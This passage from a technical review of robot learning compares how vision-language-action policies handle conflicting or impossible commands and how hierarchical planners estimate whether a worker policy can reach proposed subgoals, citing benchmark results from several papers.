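where A is the largest reduction in the distance between the gripper and the target during a run. The ratio has a maximum of 1. For example, suppose the gripper starts 40 cm from a bowl. With the valid command it comes within 2 cm, so A_valid is 38 cm. With the conflicting command it comes within 10 cm and then misses, so A_conflict is 30 cm and the ratio is 0.79. A robot that held still would score zero. A second measure gives the percentage by which the policy's movements shrank compared with the valid run.

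The table shows results without the extra prompt. The last two columns cover only the failed runs whose valid partner succeeded.

| Policy | Success with valid command | Original goal completed despite conflict | Approach ratio in failed runs | Reduction in movement in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7% | 22.5% | 0.69 | 37% |
| π0-FAST | 83.4% | 44.8% | 0.74 | 18% |
| π0 | 93.1% | 57.6% | 0.69 | 13% |
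| UniVLA | 84.1% | 59.5% | 0.70 | 20% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1% | 63.2% | 0.68 | 20% |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.0% | 69.1% | 0.67 | 32% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3% | 71.1% | 0.64 | 19% |
| π0.5 | 94.5% | 77.2% | 0.59 | 19% |

Completion rates alone overstate OpenVLA's caution. It carried out the original task in only 22.5% of the conflict runs, the lowest rate among the models, but when it failed, its gripper still covered about 69% of the usual approach on average. Most of the drop in completions therefore can't count as refusal. π0.5 completed the task most often, but when it failed, its gripper covered the smallest share of the usual approach.

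Hou and colleagues also compared the hand's paths over the first 20 actions. Average similarity in failed runs was between 0.65 and 0.85, where 1 means identical paths. This is weaker evidence, because both runs start at the same point and even a motionless arm would score above zero.

For every policy, the top quarter of failures by approach ratio had ratios of about 0.90 or more, so the gripper came nearly as close to the target as in a successful run. In other failures, the arm left the original path early, but moving elsewhere isn't a refusal either. Across all the conflict runs, movement fell by only 11% to 13% on average in each of the four groups.

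The kind of conflict affected how often the robot completed the original task. Averaged over the eight policies, it did so in 70% of runs with self-contradictory commands, 64% with absent objects, about 51% with false spatial relations, and 47% with physically impossible requests. A command that names an absent object often differs from a trained command by one word, which may be why it disrupts the task so little.

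The prompt to check the premise helped no more than Jang and colleagues' prefix, and no policy improved on all of the movement measures. For π0-FAST, the prompt reduced completions under conflict by 20.8 points, but it also reduced success on valid commands by 38.8 points. For OpenVLA, the reductions were 5.4 and 20.2 points. The prompt mostly made both policies worse at carrying out commands in general.

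### Policies trained to decline

Several groups have instead given the policy an explicit way to refuse and trained it on commands that don't match the scene. In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) built Instruct-Verify-and-Act (IVA) on LLARVA, an earlier VLA policy that outputs its actions as text and so can also output sentences. They generated two kinds of false command for simulated robot-arm tasks. Plausible commands name an object from a related task, such as a safe when the scene contains only a jar. IVA should point out that there is no safe and ask whether the user meant the jar. If the command is absurd, such as one to open an elephant, IVA should end the interaction.

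About 65% of the training episodes contained plausible false commands in a tenth of their steps, and about 20% of episodes contained absurd ones. Unlike the neutral sentences in Jang and colleagues' fine-tuning, the plausible commands are valid in some scenes and false in others, so a policy needs the image as well as the wording to tell whether a command is valid.

In tests on nine tasks, with 25 episodes per task, IVA detected every plausible false command. For absurd commands, Hsieh and colleagues report an overall detection rate of 97.8%, but their results for the individual tasks average 95.6%. LLARVA, which was not trained to refuse commands, detected none of either kind.

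The training did not clearly reduce success on valid commands. IVA succeeded 42.7% of the time and LLARVA 38.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. Results on individual tasks changed in both directions. Success fell from 40% to 32% both on opening a drawer and on turning a tap, and from 40% to 28% on putting money in a safe, but rose from 60% to 88% on sweeping dirt into a dustpan. With 25 episodes per task, some of these changes are probably chance. Both policies also succeeded too rarely on valid commands for the test to show much about how the training would affect a capable policy.

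The near-perfect detection rates come from short, regular commands in simulated scenes with few objects, much like those in training. Hsieh and colleagues haven't tested IVA on a real robot.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Leap-VLA*, found that a more recent policy also kept manipulating the scene when the instruction didn't match it. They created negative examples by pairing recorded scenes with instructions from other parts of LIBERO. A separate output, trained on these pairs, predicts whether the instruction fits the scene and freezes the robot if it doesn't. They report that this stopped the robot on mismatched instructions without reducing its success on feasible ones.

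In a two-level system, the upper level can refuse a command. *RationalVLA* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a vision-language model to produce either an action signal, which guides the low-level policy, or a reject signal, which becomes a vector of zeros and stops it. The training set has about 14,000 defective commands, including wrong colours, absent objects, movements the arm can't make and unsafe requests.

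One bad command can make later tasks fail. In one run of their test, a different policy received a command involving an orange block when the scene had none. It put the red block in the cabinet instead. The next command was to lift the red block from the table, which was now impossible, and the run ended.

The table gives the average number of valid tasks, out of five, that the system completed in a row when the wording of the commands was new to it. The right-hand column gives the results when one defective command was added at the start.

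| System | Valid commands only | After a defective command |
|---|---|---|
| Worker alone | 1.42 | 0.88 |
| Worker with GPT-4o as a filter | 1.42 | 1.30 |
| RationalVLA | 2.48 | 2.26 |

The worker alone completed more than a third fewer tasks, even though Song and colleagues had fine-tuned it to stay still when given defective commands. RationalVLA completed about 9% fewer. These losses measure the effect of bad commands on task completion, not the share of bad commands that the system rejected. With familiar wording and only valid commands, RationalVLA completed 3.53 tasks, compared with 3.35 for the worker alone, so learning to reject commands did not reduce its ordinary performance. It did worst when the command required a movement that the arm couldn't make.

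In tests on a real arm, each system received a defective command and then a valid one. RationalVLA completed the valid task in 80% of trials, compared with 8.3% for the worker with GPT-4o as a filter and 0% for the worker alone. Much of that gap arises because RationalVLA handles unfamiliar wording better, since the worker did poorly on commands with such wording even when no defective command came first.

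All these systems can see most of the relevant scene at once, but a mobile robot looking for a cup in another room can't tell from its first image whether the cup is there. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this case using scans of real buildings. A language model rewrote navigation instructions to name a plausible object that was not in the target room, and a vision model checked that it was absent. The agent has to reach the room, search it, and finish with either FOUND or NOT-FOUND. Half of the instructions remain valid, so an agent can't do well by always giving the same answer.

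The main score rewards the search as well as the answer. An episode scores zero unless the agent reaches the right room and gives the right answer. Otherwise its score is

C · min(p/ℓ, ℓ/p),

where C is the share of the room's objects that the agent saw, p is the distance it walked while searching, and ℓ is the length of a reference search. An agent that saw 80% of the objects but walked only half the reference distance would score 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Walking twice the reference distance would give the same score.

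Su and colleagues' own system, ROAM, uses a trained navigator to reach the room and a language model to direct the search. With GPT-4o, it reached the room and answered correctly in 41.4% of episodes, the best result. With GPT-3.5, it did so in 37.6%, but got the highest main score, 6.1%, because its searches were less than half as long as GPT-4o's. The GPT-3.5 version's correct answers therefore scored an average of only about 0.16 out of 1, probably because most searches were much shorter or longer than the reference.

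DUET, an earlier navigation system with NOT-FOUND added to its outputs, reached the room in 53.8% of episodes and both reached it and answered correctly in 33.8%. It often stopped before it had searched properly. Its demonstrations included example searches but no signal for when a search is complete, so it had little basis for learning when to give up.

The main results combine valid and false instructions, so they don't include a detection rate or false-alarm rate comparable with IVA's. Su and colleagues also examined the cases where ROAM wrongly answered NOT-FOUND to a valid instruction. In 55.7% of them, ROAM had failed to reach the right room, so it was never in a position to see the object. Another 31.0% came from errors in recognising the object, and 13.3% from poor control of the search.

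## Estimating whether the worker can reach a goal

IVA and RationalVLA learned to refuse bad commands by training on labelled examples of them. Such labels are harder to get when subgoals are positions or states, because the designer rarely knows which states the worker can reach from which others. A planner can instead reject subgoals that score badly on a reachability estimate, which is a learned prediction of how likely the worker is to reach a goal or how soon. The estimate matters most for goals outside the worker's training data, but learned predictions are least reliable there.

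### Values as distances

Many goal-conditioned workers already come with a reachability estimate. Suppose the worker receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the goal, with no discount for later rewards. Its total reward is then minus the number of steps it took, so its value function is

V(s, g) = −E[D_π(s, g)],

where D_π(s, g) is the number of steps the worker π takes to reach g from s. A planner that allows k steps can accept a subgoal when −V(s, g) ≤ k. In the maze with the pit, V(A, C) is −2 and V(A, D) is −3, so with k = 2 the check accepts C and rejects D.

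The check fails on impossible goals. From the pit at D, the correct value for A is minus infinity. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2019) points out that an ordinary network can't output that. Hindsight relabelling with later states doesn't help, because every relabelled goal is one the worker reached. The network has no training example for the pair (D, A), so its output depends on pairs that look similar. One of them is (A, D), the same places in reverse, which has a value of −3. If the network gives (D, A) a similar value, a planner with k = 3 will send the worker up a ledge it can't climb.

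Discounting makes the value of an unreachable goal finite, but leaves it close to the value of a distant one. With a discount of γ per step, a goal d steps away has the value

V = −(1 − γ^d) / (1 − γ).

For γ = 0.99, the value is −95.1 for a goal 300 steps away and −100 for a goal the worker never reaches. Small errors at this distance can therefore mislead the planner, as they did with HIQL.

The expected number of steps is also a poor measure when the worker sometimes fails permanently. The worker that heads from A to F and falls into the pit half the time has a 50% chance of arriving within three steps, but its expected number of steps is infinite because half of its attempts never reach F. A perfectly accurate undiscounted value function would therefore give this subgoal the same value as an impossible one.

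### Distance ensembles and false shortcuts

Eysenbach and colleagues built an early planner that depends on such distances. It treats 1,000 recorded observations as points on a map and connects two points if the predicted distance between them is below a limit. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds a route, and the worker usually receives the next point on it as a subgoal. Every intermediate subgoal is a state the agent has visited, so it must exist, but it may still be too far away.

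To represent very long distances, the value network outputs a probability for each number of steps, with a final bin for "this many or more". The correct output for an unreachable goal is then well defined, with all the probability in the final bin. When Eysenbach and colleagues used an ordinary value network without these bins, the planner did worse than random actions.

The bins allow the network to output the right answer, but they don't ensure that it does. A map of 1,000 points has about a million ordered pairs, many of them absent from training. If the network wrongly predicted that one pair in 10,000 was close, the map would contain about 100 false shortcuts, which Eysenbach and colleagues call wormholes. The route search looks for short routes, so it would tend to use these shortcuts, which is another case of a planner's search exploiting errors in its predictions.

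The remedy was an ensemble of three value networks, trained separately on the same data. For example, suppose two places are 15 steps apart and the networks estimate 2, 14 and 16 steps. The average is 10.7 and the maximum is 16, both well above the three-step limit used in the experiments, so either would remove the false shortcut. That may be why the average worked as well as the more cautious maximum. When the networks shared their image-processing layers, they tended to make the same mistakes, and the false shortcuts returned.

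In simulated houses, the ensemble raised success by 10–20% for goals at least ten steps away. In houses not used in training, the planner reached almost 80% of goals ten steps away, while the worker alone reached fewer than 20%. At 20 steps, the planner reached 40% and the worker reached almost none.

Much of the advantage over SPTM, an earlier map-based planner, came from the distance estimates. Replacing the new worker with SPTM's did not change the results, but SPTM's distances were worse at predicting whether its worker would reach its goal, probably because SPTM had learned them from an agent that moved at random.

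The distance limit still needed careful tuning, because a low limit left no route to the goal and a high one allowed more wormholes. The houses had a single storey and the agent could move in all four directions, so the experiments mostly tested distant goals rather than impossible ones.

### A network for "within k steps"

A planner that issues a new subgoal every k steps only has to determine whether the subgoal is within k steps, not its exact distance. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues built HRAC around this yes-or-no test. They define the distance between two states as the expected number of steps under the best possible policy, which may be better than the current worker.

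They also prove that restricting the planner to subgoals within k steps need not make its best plan worse. If the worker is perfect, any more distant subgoal can be replaced by one within k steps that leads to the same next k actions. For example, "go to the end of the corridor" can become "go k steps along the corridor". The proof assumes that actions have predictable results and that every state can be reached from every other, so it doesn't cover a maze with a pit the worker can't get out of.

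HRAC learns which subgoals are close enough as follows:

1. The program keeps a table of all pairs of visited places. It marks a pair as adjacent if a recorded trajectory travelled between them within k steps. The trajectories come from many stages of the worker's training, so the table can combine the best of each.
2. A network ψ turns each place into a point in an abstract space. Training moves adjacent pairs to within a distance ε of each other and pushes other pairs further apart.
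3. The planner's own training loss includes a penalty when the point for its subgoal is more than ε from the point for the current state.

For two places g_i and g_j, let d be the distance between ψ(g_i) and ψ(g_j), and let l be 1 if the table marks them as adjacent and 0 otherwise. The network's loss is

l · max(d − ε, 0) + (1 − l) · max(ε + δ − d, 0),

where δ is a margin that separates the two groups. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.2, an adjacent pair at a distance of 1.5 adds 0.5 to the loss. A non-adjacent pair at 0.9 adds 0.3, and one at 1.3 adds nothing. The planner's penalty is proportional to max(d − ε, 0), where d is now the distance between the points for the current state and the subgoal.

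Unlike a value function trained only on reached goals, this network has negative examples, but some of them are wrong. In the maze, F is three steps from A, but no single recording contains the whole trip, so with k = 3 the table would mark the pair as non-adjacent. The network also can't represent a one-way route, because the distance it uses between two points is the same in both directions. The worker can get from C down to D in one step but can't climb back, yet the network must give the same answer for both directions.

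Zhang and colleagues compared HRAC with HIRO, which has no reachability penalty, on five simulated tasks. Averaged over five runs, HRAC did about as well as HIRO on a grid maze with frequent rewards and better on the other four tasks. A version with a perfect adjacency table performed about the same as HRAC, so errors in the learned table had little effect on performance on these tasks.

HRAC also did better than a version that gave the planner a fixed negative reward for each non-adjacent subgoal, similar to the penalty in Hierarchical Actor-Critic. HRAC's penalty is differentiable, so it gives the planner a direction in which to move the subgoal, while a negative reward only marks the subgoal as bad.

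The goals in these experiments were two-dimensional positions. In the continuous tasks, the program divided the space into one-unit squares. The table grows with the square of the number of visited places, so 10,000 places would need 100 million entries. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a complete table becomes impractical for very large state spaces.

### Recording where the worker stopped

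The worker's own failures are another source of negative examples. Hindsight relabelling of the planner's data removes them by replacing each subgoal the worker missed with a place it reached. *Strict Subgoal Execution* (SSE; Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) keeps the failures. The planner chooses a subgoal anywhere on the map, and a graph search finds a series of waypoints for the worker to follow. If the worker misses the subgoal, the episode ends.

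The planner learns from three types of record:

- **Success:** the subgoal, with the reward collected on the way. The episode then continues.
- **Failure:** the original subgoal, with a reward of zero and the end of the episode, so the planner gives up all later rewards.
- **Partial success:** the last waypoint the worker reached, recorded as if it had been the subgoal, with the reward collected up to that point.

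Suppose the planner in the maze tells the worker to go from A to F, and the worker passes B and C, then falls into the pit. The program stores F as a failure and C as a partial success. Over many attempts, these records separate the subgoals the worker can reach from those it can't. Hierarchical Actor-Critic also penalises missed subgoals, but only in a sample of test attempts.

SSE stores the frontier in the planner's value function and doesn't separately estimate the probability that the worker will reach a subgoal. A low value can mean either that the worker won't reach the subgoal or that reaching it wouldn't help with the task, so the estimate can't be reused unchanged for a different task.

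SSE also uses failures to choose safer routes. It multiplies the length of each connection on the map by

max(1, c · ρ),

where ρ is the share of failures recorded around the next waypoint and c is usually 5. With a failure share of 0.1, the length doesn't change. With 0.5, the connection counts as 2.5 times as long, so the search looks for a detour. If the only route runs through a risky area, the worker still takes it.

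A planner trained this way could become too cautious and avoid any area where the worker failed early in training. To counter this, a separate exploration policy chooses the subgoals in every episode at first and in 10–20% of episodes later. It picks the final goal, the subgoal the planner currently ranks highest, or a rarely visited area, each a third of the time.

Hwang and colleagues compared two versions of SSE with seven earlier methods, including HIRO and HRAC, on nine simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks. They report that both versions outperformed the others across the tasks, with results averaged over five runs. Two other graph-based methods, BEAG and NGTE, also did reasonably well in the simpler mazes. The earlier methods largely failed on tasks with intermediate objectives, such as collecting a key before going to the goal.

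The table shows how many training episodes three of the methods needed to reach 60% success, and the average computing time per episode.

| Task | SSE | BEAG | NGTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with a narrow passage | 432 episodes, 5.9 s each | 425 episodes, 6.5 s each | 726 episodes, 12.7 s each |
| Collect a key, then reach the goal | 1,658 episodes, 18.1 s each | Never, 57.3 s each | Never, 119.1 s each |

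In the maze with a narrow passage, SSE and BEAG learned about equally fast, so SSE's advantage was clearest on the longer task. These comparisons used fixed goals. When Hwang and colleagues varied the goals during training, SSE, BEAG and NGTE all did well in the mazes, but only SSE consistently completed the task with a key.

On a harder task with two keys, SSE learned nothing when the researchers either replaced its failure records with an ordinary replay memory or used conventional hindsight relabelling. With the same changes, it had some success on simpler maps. Failure records therefore seem to matter most when a task requires several correct subgoals in a row.

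### A separate feasibility evaluator

SSE identifies unreachable subgoals after the worker has failed to reach them. Zhao and colleagues train a separate network, the feasibility evaluator, to predict which subgoals are unreachable before the worker tries them. The network learns from the agent's recorded steps and the planner's proposed subgoals, and it can be added to an existing agent without changing how that agent generates subgoals.

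The evaluator estimates the distribution of D(s, g) for the current worker. After a recorded step from s to s′, it applies the update

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g).

If s′ satisfies the goal, D(s′, g) is 0, so the goal was one step away. If the episode ended at s′ without reaching the goal, for example because the agent walked into lava, D(s′, g) is infinite. Otherwise, the evaluator uses its own current estimate for s′, assuming that the worker continues to pursue g from there.

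The network outputs a histogram, with one bin for each number of steps and a last bin for "later or never". One histogram therefore gives the τ-feasibility, the chance of arriving within τ steps, for every τ shorter than the last bin. Suppose that for some target the evaluator outputs the following:

| Arrival | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

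The chance of arriving within three steps is 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.50, and within four steps it is 0.70. In the remaining 0.30, the worker may arrive later or never arrive, and the histogram doesn't distinguish between the two.

Suppose the target is impossible, such as a picture of the grid with no agent in it, and an untrained evaluator gives it this same histogram from every state. No recorded step reaches the target, so no update sets the distance to 0. Instead, each update shifts all the probabilities one step farther.

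| Updates | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Later or never | Chance within 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Real training is slower because each update moves the network only part of the way. The evaluator can still learn that a target is unreachable without being given a label. For a reachable target, the steps that arrive at it keep returning probability to the first bin, and later updates pass this on to earlier states.

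The same process can combine steps from separate recordings. In the maze, the evaluator learns from the step from C to F that F is one step from C if the worker turns that way. Training on the steps from A to B and from B to C then passes this estimate back to A. Since the worker turns towards F only half the time, the estimate for reaching F from A should settle at 0.5 for step 3 and 0.5 for "later or never". HRAC's table would have marked A and F as non-adjacent.

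### Which targets the evaluator trains on

The update corrects the evaluator only for targets that appear in its training. If those were all later states from the same episode, it would have the same gap as the value function at the start of this section. Zhao and colleagues therefore mix targets from three sources:

- **The same episode (50%).** These include states from before and after the current one. Most are close by, and they teach the evaluator about the short trips that matter most for planning.
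- **Other episodes of the same task (25%).** These add distant states and real states that are now closed off.
- **The planner's own generator (25%).** These include states that can't exist, which no recording would contain.

The game with the sword and shield shows why the second source is necessary. Suppose the agent picked up the shield first in an old episode and the sword first in a new one. Once it holds the sword, it can never hold only the shield. Neither episode contains both a sword-only state and a shield-only state, so the evaluator can learn this only from a pair that takes one state from each episode.

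More variety has a drawback when the amount of training is fixed, because every distant or impossible target replaces a nearby, reachable one. Adding generated targets seemed to make the evaluator less accurate about reachable states in one experiment, but made it much more accurate about them in another.

The mixture of training targets that works well for the evaluator can also harm the generator. When Zhao and colleagues trained the generator on targets from the whole episode or from other episodes, it proposed closed-off states more often than when they trained it only on later states. They therefore trained the generator only on later states in their main experiments and kept the wider mixture for the evaluator.

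### Choosing a threshold

A trained network rarely outputs exactly zero, so a working check needs a threshold above zero, and the right one depends on the cost of a miss. Suppose reaching a subgoal is worth G and missing it costs L. If the alternative to issuing the subgoal is worth nothing, it is worth issuing when its chance of success p satisfies

p > L / (G + L).

With G = 4 and L = 1, the threshold is 0.2, so the example target passes with its 0.50 chance of arrival within three steps. If L is 16 because a miss could send the robot into lava, the threshold rises to 0.8 and the same target fails. The time limit also matters, because the target has only a 0.05 chance of arrival within one step.

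This calculation requires probabilities that match real success rates. Zhao and colleagues measured the error in the evaluator's average predicted distance, which doesn't show whether the worker reaches half of the targets rated 0.5. Before setting a threshold this way, an engineer should compare the predicted probabilities with the worker's actual success rates.

### Tests against exact answers

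In most environments, researchers can't check a feasibility estimate exactly, because they don't know which targets are reachable. Zhao and colleagues therefore used two small grid games in which a program could calculate whether each target was reachable from each state. One was the game with the sword, shield and monster. The other had only lava and a goal, so its real states never became unreachable in the way they could in the first game.

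They added the evaluator to three kinds of agent:

- **Skipper** generates candidate states, estimates the distances between them and plans a route through the resulting graph.
- **LEAP** searches for a chain of subgoals, as before, but now scores each chain with the evaluator's distance estimates.
- **Dyna** doesn't issue subgoals. It imagines single steps and uses them as extra training data for its value function.

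The researchers trained Skipper and LEAP on 50 grids and tested them on new grids with less or more lava. Each result averages 20 runs with different random seeds. In the game with the sword and shield, about 3% of the generator's targets were impossible states and about 5% were real states that the agent could no longer reach.

Even a low rate of infeasible subgoals matters when a plan contains several subgoals. If 8% of subgoals are infeasible and a planner picks three independently, 22% of its plans will contain at least one infeasible subgoal. This affects LEAP more than Skipper, because one infeasible subgoal makes LEAP's whole chain unusable, while Skipper can choose another route through its graph. LEAP failed so often on the 12 × 12 version of the sword game that the researchers used an 8 × 8 grid instead.

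Skipper already had a reachability estimate, so the experiment compared a specially trained estimate with an ordinary one. The specially trained estimate had smaller errors on both kinds of infeasible target and on distant reachable targets. With it, Skipper chose infeasible targets less often and succeeded more often on new grids. LEAP also chose fewer infeasible subgoals and did better on new grids, with a larger improvement in the lava game than in the sword game. Zhao and colleagues plot these effects as curves with 95% confidence intervals but don't state their sizes.

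For Dyna, the evaluator estimated the probability that each imagined next state was reachable in one step, and the program discarded the update if that probability was below 5%. Dyna's value estimates became more accurate and its performance on the training grids improved significantly. Dyna is the only one of the three agents for which the paper gives an explicit rejection threshold.

The best mixture of training targets depended on the game and the agent. In the sword game, where most of Skipper's infeasible targets were closed-off states, Skipper did best on new grids when trained without generated targets. LEAP in the same game and Skipper in the lava game did best without targets from other episodes. The full mixture is therefore a compromise for designers who don't know in advance which errors their planner will make.

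Zhao and colleagues also tested targets that cover several states, such as "this cell or any cell next to it". Such a target is feasible if the worker can reach at least one of its states, so adding impossible states doesn't change whether it is feasible. The evaluator used data from an agent that walked at random, and its estimates again moved towards the true values.

The method has had less success outside grid games. Zhao and colleagues added the evaluator to DreamerV2, an agent that learns from imagined sequences, and tested it on Atari games. After 100,000 steps of play, the improvement was negligible. They suggest that the agent's internal description of the game was still changing too much for the evaluator to adapt, but they didn't have the computing resources to test longer training.

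Unlike the grid games, DreamerV2 also doesn't supply a rule for when a state satisfies a target. The evaluator needs this rule to determine when the distance is 0. Identical grids are easy to match, but DreamerV2's internal states almost never repeat exactly, so the researchers had to define a match by how close two states were and whether the agent predicted similar rewards and values for them. If such a rule is too strict, reachable targets will look impossible, and if it is too loose, the evaluator will count misses as successes.

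### Goals the worker could still learn

The evaluator predicts what the current worker will do, which is what a planner needs to know before issuing a command, but this prediction can be a poor basis for choosing training goals. An inexperienced worker may have almost no chance of reaching F, even if a better one would reach it every time. If the planner rejects F because the estimate is low, the worker gets less practice on the route to F, and the estimate may never rise.

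HRAC has the opposite weakness. Its table marks a pair as adjacent if any version of the worker travelled between them within k steps, so it can approve a subgoal that the current worker would miss. Using both types of estimate would help to distinguish subgoals that no policy can reach from those that some policy can reach but the current worker can't, which are worth practising. During training, a planner could also deliberately issue some rejected subgoals, much as SSE's exploration policy chooses rarely visited areas.

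Old failures can have a similar effect in SSE. Its replay memory holds up to 2.5 million records, so the worker's early failures may remain there long after it has improved, and new successes then have to outweigh them.

### Errors in the evaluator

The evaluator is also a network with a limited training distribution. Zhao's thesis expanding on this work, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), notes that judging a target requires understanding whether and how the agent could reach it. The evaluator must therefore generalise about the worker's abilities as well as the environment. The test grids had new layouts but the same rules and objects as the training grids, so they don't show how well the evaluator would judge a new kind of obstacle.

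A planner that searches many candidates is also likely to find the evaluator's mistakes. LEAP's search in these experiments considered 512 chains of subgoals in each of ten rounds, or 5,120 chains. If 1,000 of them were infeasible and the evaluator wrongly approved 0.5% of those, five would pass, and the search would choose one of them if its predicted result was good enough. Training on generated targets reduces this risk, but the targets a search selects may be unusual even for the generator. An ensemble of evaluators might catch some of these errors, as it did for wormholes, though Zhao and colleagues used a single network.

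The evaluator would also accept the command into the unseen glass pane, and only further training on the failed attempts could correct the error. SSE's failure counts would respond slowly too. After 1,000 visits to an area without a failure, the next 250 visits would all have to fail to bring the failure share to 0.2, the level above which SSE starts to avoid the route.

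## Checking subgoals before a robot skill executes them

The feasibility evaluator learns from the agent's own planner and worker. Many robots instead combine a worker with a planner pretrained on text or images from the web. That pretraining gives the planner no information about what the robot can do. Designers can add a check that scores each proposed subgoal before the worker receives it. Some checks measure whether the subgoal helps with the task and others measure whether the worker can reach it, and a subgoal can easily pass one kind and fail the other.

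### Usefulness multiplied by the chance of success

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, introduced SayCan, in which a language model plans for a mobile robot in an office kitchen. A language model asked to help with a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no use to a robot that doesn't have one. SayCan therefore limits the planner to a fixed list of skills, short tasks such as "find a sponge" that the worker has practised. It scores each skill by multiplying two probabilities:

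score(π) = p(ℓ_π | i) · p(c_π | s, ℓ_π).

Each skill π is scored using two probabilities. The first is the language model's probability that the skill's description, ℓ_π, is the right next step for the instruction i. The second is the probability that the worker completes the skill, an event written c_π, from the current state s. A value function trained with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure estimates this second probability. The robot executes the skill with the highest score, adds it to the plan and repeats the process until "done" scores highest.

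Suppose someone has spilled a drink and the sponge is out of sight. The language model ranks picking up the sponge as the best first step.

| Skill | Language model | Success from here | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The product changes that choice, so the robot looks for a sponge first. Going to the table is the easiest skill, but the robot doesn't select it because it contributes less to the task.

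In a mock kitchen with 101 instructions, human raters judged 84% of SayCan's plans to be correct, compared with 67% when the language model chose steps without the value functions. The value functions helped most on 11 instructions where the right step depended on the robot's situation, such as whether it was already holding the can it had to deliver. They raised the share of correct plans for these instructions from 18% to 64%.

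With SayCan, the robot completed 74% of the tasks in the mock kitchen. It completed 60% in a real kitchen, although the share of correct plans fell only from 84% to 81%. The value functions came from reinforcement learning even when the worker had learned a skill by imitation, so their estimates didn't always describe the policy that carried out the skill. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues attribute 35% of the system's errors to the value functions and the rest to the language model. They acknowledge that SayCan can't easily react when a skill fails despite a high value.

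### The best of several bad options

SayCan's product only ranks the skills. Suppose the robot is now in an empty corridor, where the three skills have success probabilities of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.02. The products are 0.030, 0.012 and 0.002, so the robot tries to pick up the sponge, with a 5% chance of success. The robot can stop only by choosing "done", which means that the plan is complete, not that every skill on the list would fail.

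Rejecting any skill whose chance of success is below a minimum solves this. With a minimum of 0.2, two skills remain in the first situation and none in the corridor, so the planner would have to do something else there.

The floor should apply to the success probability, not to its product with the language model's probability for the skill. A product of 0.03 could belong to a relevant skill that will almost certainly fail (0.60 × 0.05) or to an irrelevant one that will certainly succeed (0.03 × 1). Adding skills to the list also divides the language model's probability among more options, which lowers the products without making any skill harder.

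*PhysV2A* (2026), a system that turns videos into robot-arm trajectories, first discards any candidate that breaks a hard constraint, for example by leaving the arm's workspace or exceeding a joint limit. It then ranks the remaining candidates by a weighted sum of six scores, each between 0 and 1.

Ranking trajectories only by the weighted sum of their six scores would be unsafe. One score, with a weight of 0.20, measures whether the arm's joints can consistently produce the required hand positions. A trajectory that scored 0 on this and 1 on everything else would total 0.80 and rank above one that scored 0.75 throughout. Hard screening is meant to remove the first trajectory before the ranking. However, these checks are mostly geometric, and a learned low-level policy can fail at a movement that its arm could physically make.

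### Skills the value function has never seen

A floor is no help when the estimate itself is wrong, and value functions can give high scores to situations that were absent from their training. Agia, Migimatsu and colleagues (2022), in *STAP*, met this problem while planning sequences of skills. Each of their skills has a learned policy that chooses parameters, such as where to grasp an object, and a fixed program that carries out the movement. A value function Q(s, a) estimates the probability that the skill succeeds from state s with parameters a. STAP looks for the parameters that maximise the expected product over the whole sequence of H skills:

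J = E[Q₁(s₁, a₁) · Q₂(s₂, a₂) · … · Q_H(s_H, a_H)].

A learned model predicts every state after the first. Suppose the robot must pick up a hook and use it to pull a block closer. Grasping the hook in the middle might succeed 95% of the time but leave too little reach, so that the pull then succeeds only 20% of the time and the whole plan succeeds 19% of the time. Grasping it near the end might succeed 80% of the time and allow a pull that works 90% of the time, so the whole plan succeeds 72% of the time. Checking only the next skill would favor the middle grasp, even though the plan is then much more likely to fail.

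The search can also reach a predicted state that did not appear in the next skill's training, and favor it because its estimated value is falsely high. Agia and colleagues therefore propose filtering out values that are too uncertain.

*Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to choose skills, which created a more obvious kind of unfamiliar input. The model sometimes proposed picking up the table, or putting down a dish that the robot wasn't holding. Each skill's data consisted of a million simulated attempts, including many failures, but all of them were for commands that made sense. The value functions had precision and recall above 95%, but those figures did not show how the functions would score commands that made no sense.

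The remedy was to train eight value functions for each skill and measure how much they differ. Text2Motion rejects a skill if

Var[Q₁(s, a), …, Q₈(s, a)] ≥ ε,

where the subscripts now number the eight networks and ε is a threshold set separately for each skill. If four networks output 0.9 and four output 0.1, the variance is 0.16 and the skill fails the test. If all eight output 0.5, the variance is zero and the skill passes, because the networks agree that it works half the time. Variance therefore measures how well the networks know the situation, which is a separate matter from how likely the skill is to succeed.

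To set the thresholds, Lin and colleagues generated 100,000 nonsensical inputs for each skill. This took under an hour because the right answer was always failure, so they didn't have to run anything in the simulator. The variance on these inputs was about ten times the variance on the training data, so a threshold could catch the nonsensical inputs while rarely rejecting familiar ones. The thresholds were 0.10 for picking and pulling, 0.12 for placing and 0.06 for pushing.

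Without the test, some nonsensical skills received falsely high values and the planner selected them, which led to control errors and other failures during execution. The main experiments don't measure how much the test contributed, because every planner in them used it. Text2Motion succeeded on 82% of a set of tabletop problems and planners modelled on SayCan succeeded on 13%, but that gap reflects the benefit of planning the whole sequence. On the two tasks where the instructions nearly listed the steps, the SayCan-style planners completed 50–80% of the subgoals but finished the task at most 20% of the time, because early choices made later skills impossible.

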